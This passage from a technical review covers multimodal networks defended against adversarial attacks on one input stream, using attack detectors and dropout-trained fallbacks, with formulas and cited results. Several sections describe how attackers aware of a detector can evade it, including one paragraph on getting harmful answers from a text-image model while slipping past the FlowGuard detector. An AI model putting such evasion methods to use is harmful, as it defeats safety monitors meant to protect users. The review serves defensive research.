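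These figures aren't strict upper limits, because an attacked stream can still carry useful information. In the *Supplementary Materials* published with the paper, Yang, Lin and colleagues also computed attacks on a network that used only pictures and tried them on the defended network. The defended network scored 24.5 percent on EPIC-Kitchens, compared with 21.9 percent for the network without pictures.

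On two of the tasks, a fallback is nearly useless without detection. When the group replaced the trained detector with a random one, the score with attacked images fell to 17.9 on KITTI cars and 0.0 on EPIC-Kitchens. On CMU-MOSI with attacked sound, however, the random detector scored 74.5, slightly more than the trained one, so most of the improvement there must have come from training the fusion layers on attacks.

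Training the detector with labels for the attacked stream also mattered. A rival method that learned stream weights from attacked examples without these labels scored 57.2 on KITTI cars and 6.2 on EPIC-Kitchens under the same image attacks. Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer, retrained on attacks, scored 4.0 and 6.6, respectively.

Removing a stream also requires that its data haven't already mixed with the others. The supplement compares two networks that classify short videos from five frames, one of which is under attack. The network that joined the frames before extracting features scored 22.5 percent, and the one that processed them separately scored 67.0 percent. On clean frames, the two were within 3 points of each other.

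### What detection and fallback are worth together

Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of attacks after which the system removes the right stream. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of clean inputs from which it removes a good one. If detection doesn't depend on how hard an example is, the expected accuracy is

$$A_{\text{attack}} = d\,A_{\text{without}} + (1-d)\,A_{\text{fooled}}$$

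$$A_{\text{clean}} = (1-f)\,A_{\text{all}} + f\,A_{\text{without}}$$

*A*<sub>without</sub> is the accuracy without the stream, *A*<sub>fooled</sub> the accuracy when the attacked stream stays in, and *A*<sub>all</sub> the accuracy with all streams clean.

Suppose, for illustration, that a network is right 90 percent of the time on clean inputs and 10 percent of the time when it uses an attacked stream. Without the stream, it is right 40 percent of the time after ordinary training and 80 percent after training with modality dropout. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent.

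| Condition | Ordinary training | With modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Attack, 90% detected | 37% | 73% |
| Attack, 10% detected | 13% | 17% |

Modality dropout improves accuracy under attack by 36 points with the good detector and by 4 with the poor one, because its benefit is proportional to the detection rate. It also reduces the accuracy lost to false alarms. With the good detector and modality dropout, the defense improves overall accuracy if more than about 0.8 percent of inputs are attacks, compared with about 8.5 percent with ordinary training.

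The formula roughly fits the measured results. For EPIC-Kitchens with attacked images, it gives 0.734 × 21.9 + 0.266 × 0.0 = 16.1, compared with the measured 16.8. For KITTI cars with attacked images, it gives 85.5, compared with the measured 85.1. The fit must be partly luck, because the defense blends its fusion networks instead of choosing one, and average precision is not the same measure as accuracy.

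### When disagreement doesn't identify the culprit

A majority vote needs at least three redundant streams, but most of the driving detectors described earlier have only a camera and a lidar. If those two disagree, there is no way to tell from the disagreement alone which one is at fault. Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more streams.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point about cameras and radar. They suggest measuring disagreement as the difference between the two distance estimates divided by their combined uncertainty. If the camera puts a car at 30 meters and the radar puts it at 40, each with an uncertainty of 1 meter, the disagreement is 10 / 2 = 5. The result is the same whichever sensor is wrong. Trusting the sensor with the lower uncertainty doesn't solve this, because an attacked sensor can give a wrong estimate with low uncertainty.

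They propose predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own motion, then checking which sensor departs from the prediction. They also suggest including modality dropout when training the part that judges reliability. They tested neither idea. A long attack could also distort the predictions, because they come from earlier fused frames.

Even three streams may not be independent of one another. KITTI's stereo depth map comes from camera images, so a printed patch on a real car could affect both it and the color image. Yang and colleagues digitally attacked one stream and left the other two untouched, which is easier to detect than a change to two streams at once.

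An attacker may also make the streams agree. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated a false object that appears in the camera image and at the matching place in the lidar data, so a consistency check does not detect it.

Streams that carry different information are harder to compare. On KITTI, where the streams overlap heavily, the detector correctly identified the attacked stream at least 93 percent of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens, it caught only 73 percent of attacks on the pictures and raised false alarms on 33 percent of clean clips. Relying on the remaining streams also works less well when overlap is low, because they contain less of the lost information.

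Those false alarms did not visibly reduce clean accuracy, which was 31.4 percent with the defense and 30.2 percent without it. The formula would predict a loss of about 2 points. Blending the fusion networks probably reduced the effect of the mistakes, and the extra training may have made up for the rest.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can search for a change to the input that causes an error and also looks normal to the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detecting such attacks can be as hard as classifying them correctly. Detectors often seem effective only because they were tested against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

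Yang and colleagues found that both defenses scored lower against attacks computed on the full network than against attacks computed on a pictures-only network. On EPIC-Kitchens, the latent ensemble layer fell from 21.1 percent, almost the score of a network that never receives the pictures, to 6.6 percent. The odd-one-out defense fell less, from 24.5 to 16.8 percent. But it was trained on the same kind of ten-step attack that it faced in the main test, and an attack with more steps, or one that targets the detector first, might lower its score further.

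A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of an attacked stream, because the attack can lower that estimate. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, tested ECML, a 2024 method that estimates how much evidence each stream provides and was designed for streams that conflict. On a set of face images, PGD on one randomly chosen stream reduced ECML's accuracy from 93.7 to 41.6 percent and also reduced its estimated uncertainty.

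The definition of uncertainty helps explain this. For *K* classes with evidence *e*ₖ for each, it is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}$$

With ten classes and 40 units of evidence in total, *u* = 10 / 50 = 0.2. If an attack adds 50 units of evidence for a wrong class, *u* falls to 10 / 100 = 0.1, because added evidence lowers *u* whether or not it is correct.

Wang and colleagues' own defense trains on attacks, separates features that look reliable from those that don't, and tries to repair the unreliable-looking ones. It scored 97.8 percent on the clean faces and 89.0 percent under attack. On a set of scene photographs, its score fell further under attack, from 74.4 to 48.7 percent. They don't report an attack aimed specifically at the part that separates the features.

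*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for FlowGuard, a detector for models that read text and images. FlowGuard compares the model's predictions from the image alone, the text alone and both together. In the test, the attacker tried to obtain a harmful answer while keeping these three predictions close to their normal pattern. Only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded under the strictest version of this constraint, apparently because it left the attacker few ways to produce a harmful answer.

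That attacker knew the detector but couldn't compute gradients through its final decision rule, so it minimized the distance from typical harmless inputs instead. An attack using a better substitute for the rule might be more effective. FlowGuard also only detects attacks and has no fallback.

Some attackers may want to trigger the detector, because a small, conspicuous change to a good lidar scan could make the system discard it. In the illustrative example, losing the scan would lower accuracy from 90 to 80 percent with modality dropout, but to 40 percent without it. Dropout limits the damage here, as long as the attacker can't also corrupt the remaining streams.

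### Detectors paired with dropout-trained fallbacks

*M3F-UAV* (Gao, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of combining the two steps. It presents a system for locating and communicating with drones that uses camera images, depth maps, lidar and measurements of the radio channel. The researchers drop streams at random during pretraining, then train a separate detector for each stream on blacked-out images and depth maps and on very noisy lidar and radio data. The system removes any stream that its detector flags.

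One task is to choose the best radio beam for reaching the drone. The table shows how often the system's first choice was right, averaged over four scenarios. With every stream intact, it was right 89.2 percent of the time.

| Failed stream | Left in (%) | Detected and removed (%) | Never available (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 53.6 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Depth | 52.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Lidar | 77.4 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
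| Radio channel | 39.7 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

Removing the failed stream was always better than keeping it. The last two columns are identical, which suggests that the detector caught every failure. That is plausible for a black image, but the match is surprising because Gao and colleagues describe fine-tuning the models in those two columns in different ways. They give no false-alarm rate and tested no attacks.

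Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, use modality dropout to train both a fallback and the router that controls when it is used. Their addition to camera-lidar detectors, Grace-BEV, makes two bird's-eye maps from the images, one guided by lidar and one made without it. The router weights each map based on the lidar features.

Without lidar, Grace-BEV raised a BEVFusion detector's mAP on nuScenes from 0.0 to 32.8, about the same as the 32.6 of a detector trained on cameras alone. Most of this gain came from falling back on the image-based map, which scored 31.6 when used alone. The router's choice of weights added the other 1.2 points.

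The router's weights don't reliably show when a stream has failed. Its average weight on the lidar-guided map was 0.81 with clean data and still about 0.49 with no lidar. Zhang and colleagues caution that this weight isn't a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability. The 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with the router's score without lidar. A fixed weight of 0.5 scored only 24.1 in that test, and the router should have scored about the same, because without lidar data it should receive the same input in every scene and give the same weight.

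MoME's router likewise learned from blanked sensors, which are much easier to learn to recognize than sensors that return bad data. Park and colleagues argue that this training carries over to other failures, but the router hardly reacted to night scenes, as described earlier.

No one seems to have tested a dropout-trained fallback against an attacker who knows its detector. This test would need care with a system like M3F-UAV, whose detector makes a yes-or-no decision. PGD gets no useful gradient from such a decision, so an attack could fail for that reason alone and make the defense look stronger than it is. *Learning to Verify* recommends attacking the detector directly and reporting how often the attacks succeed, to show whether they were strong enough to test the defense.
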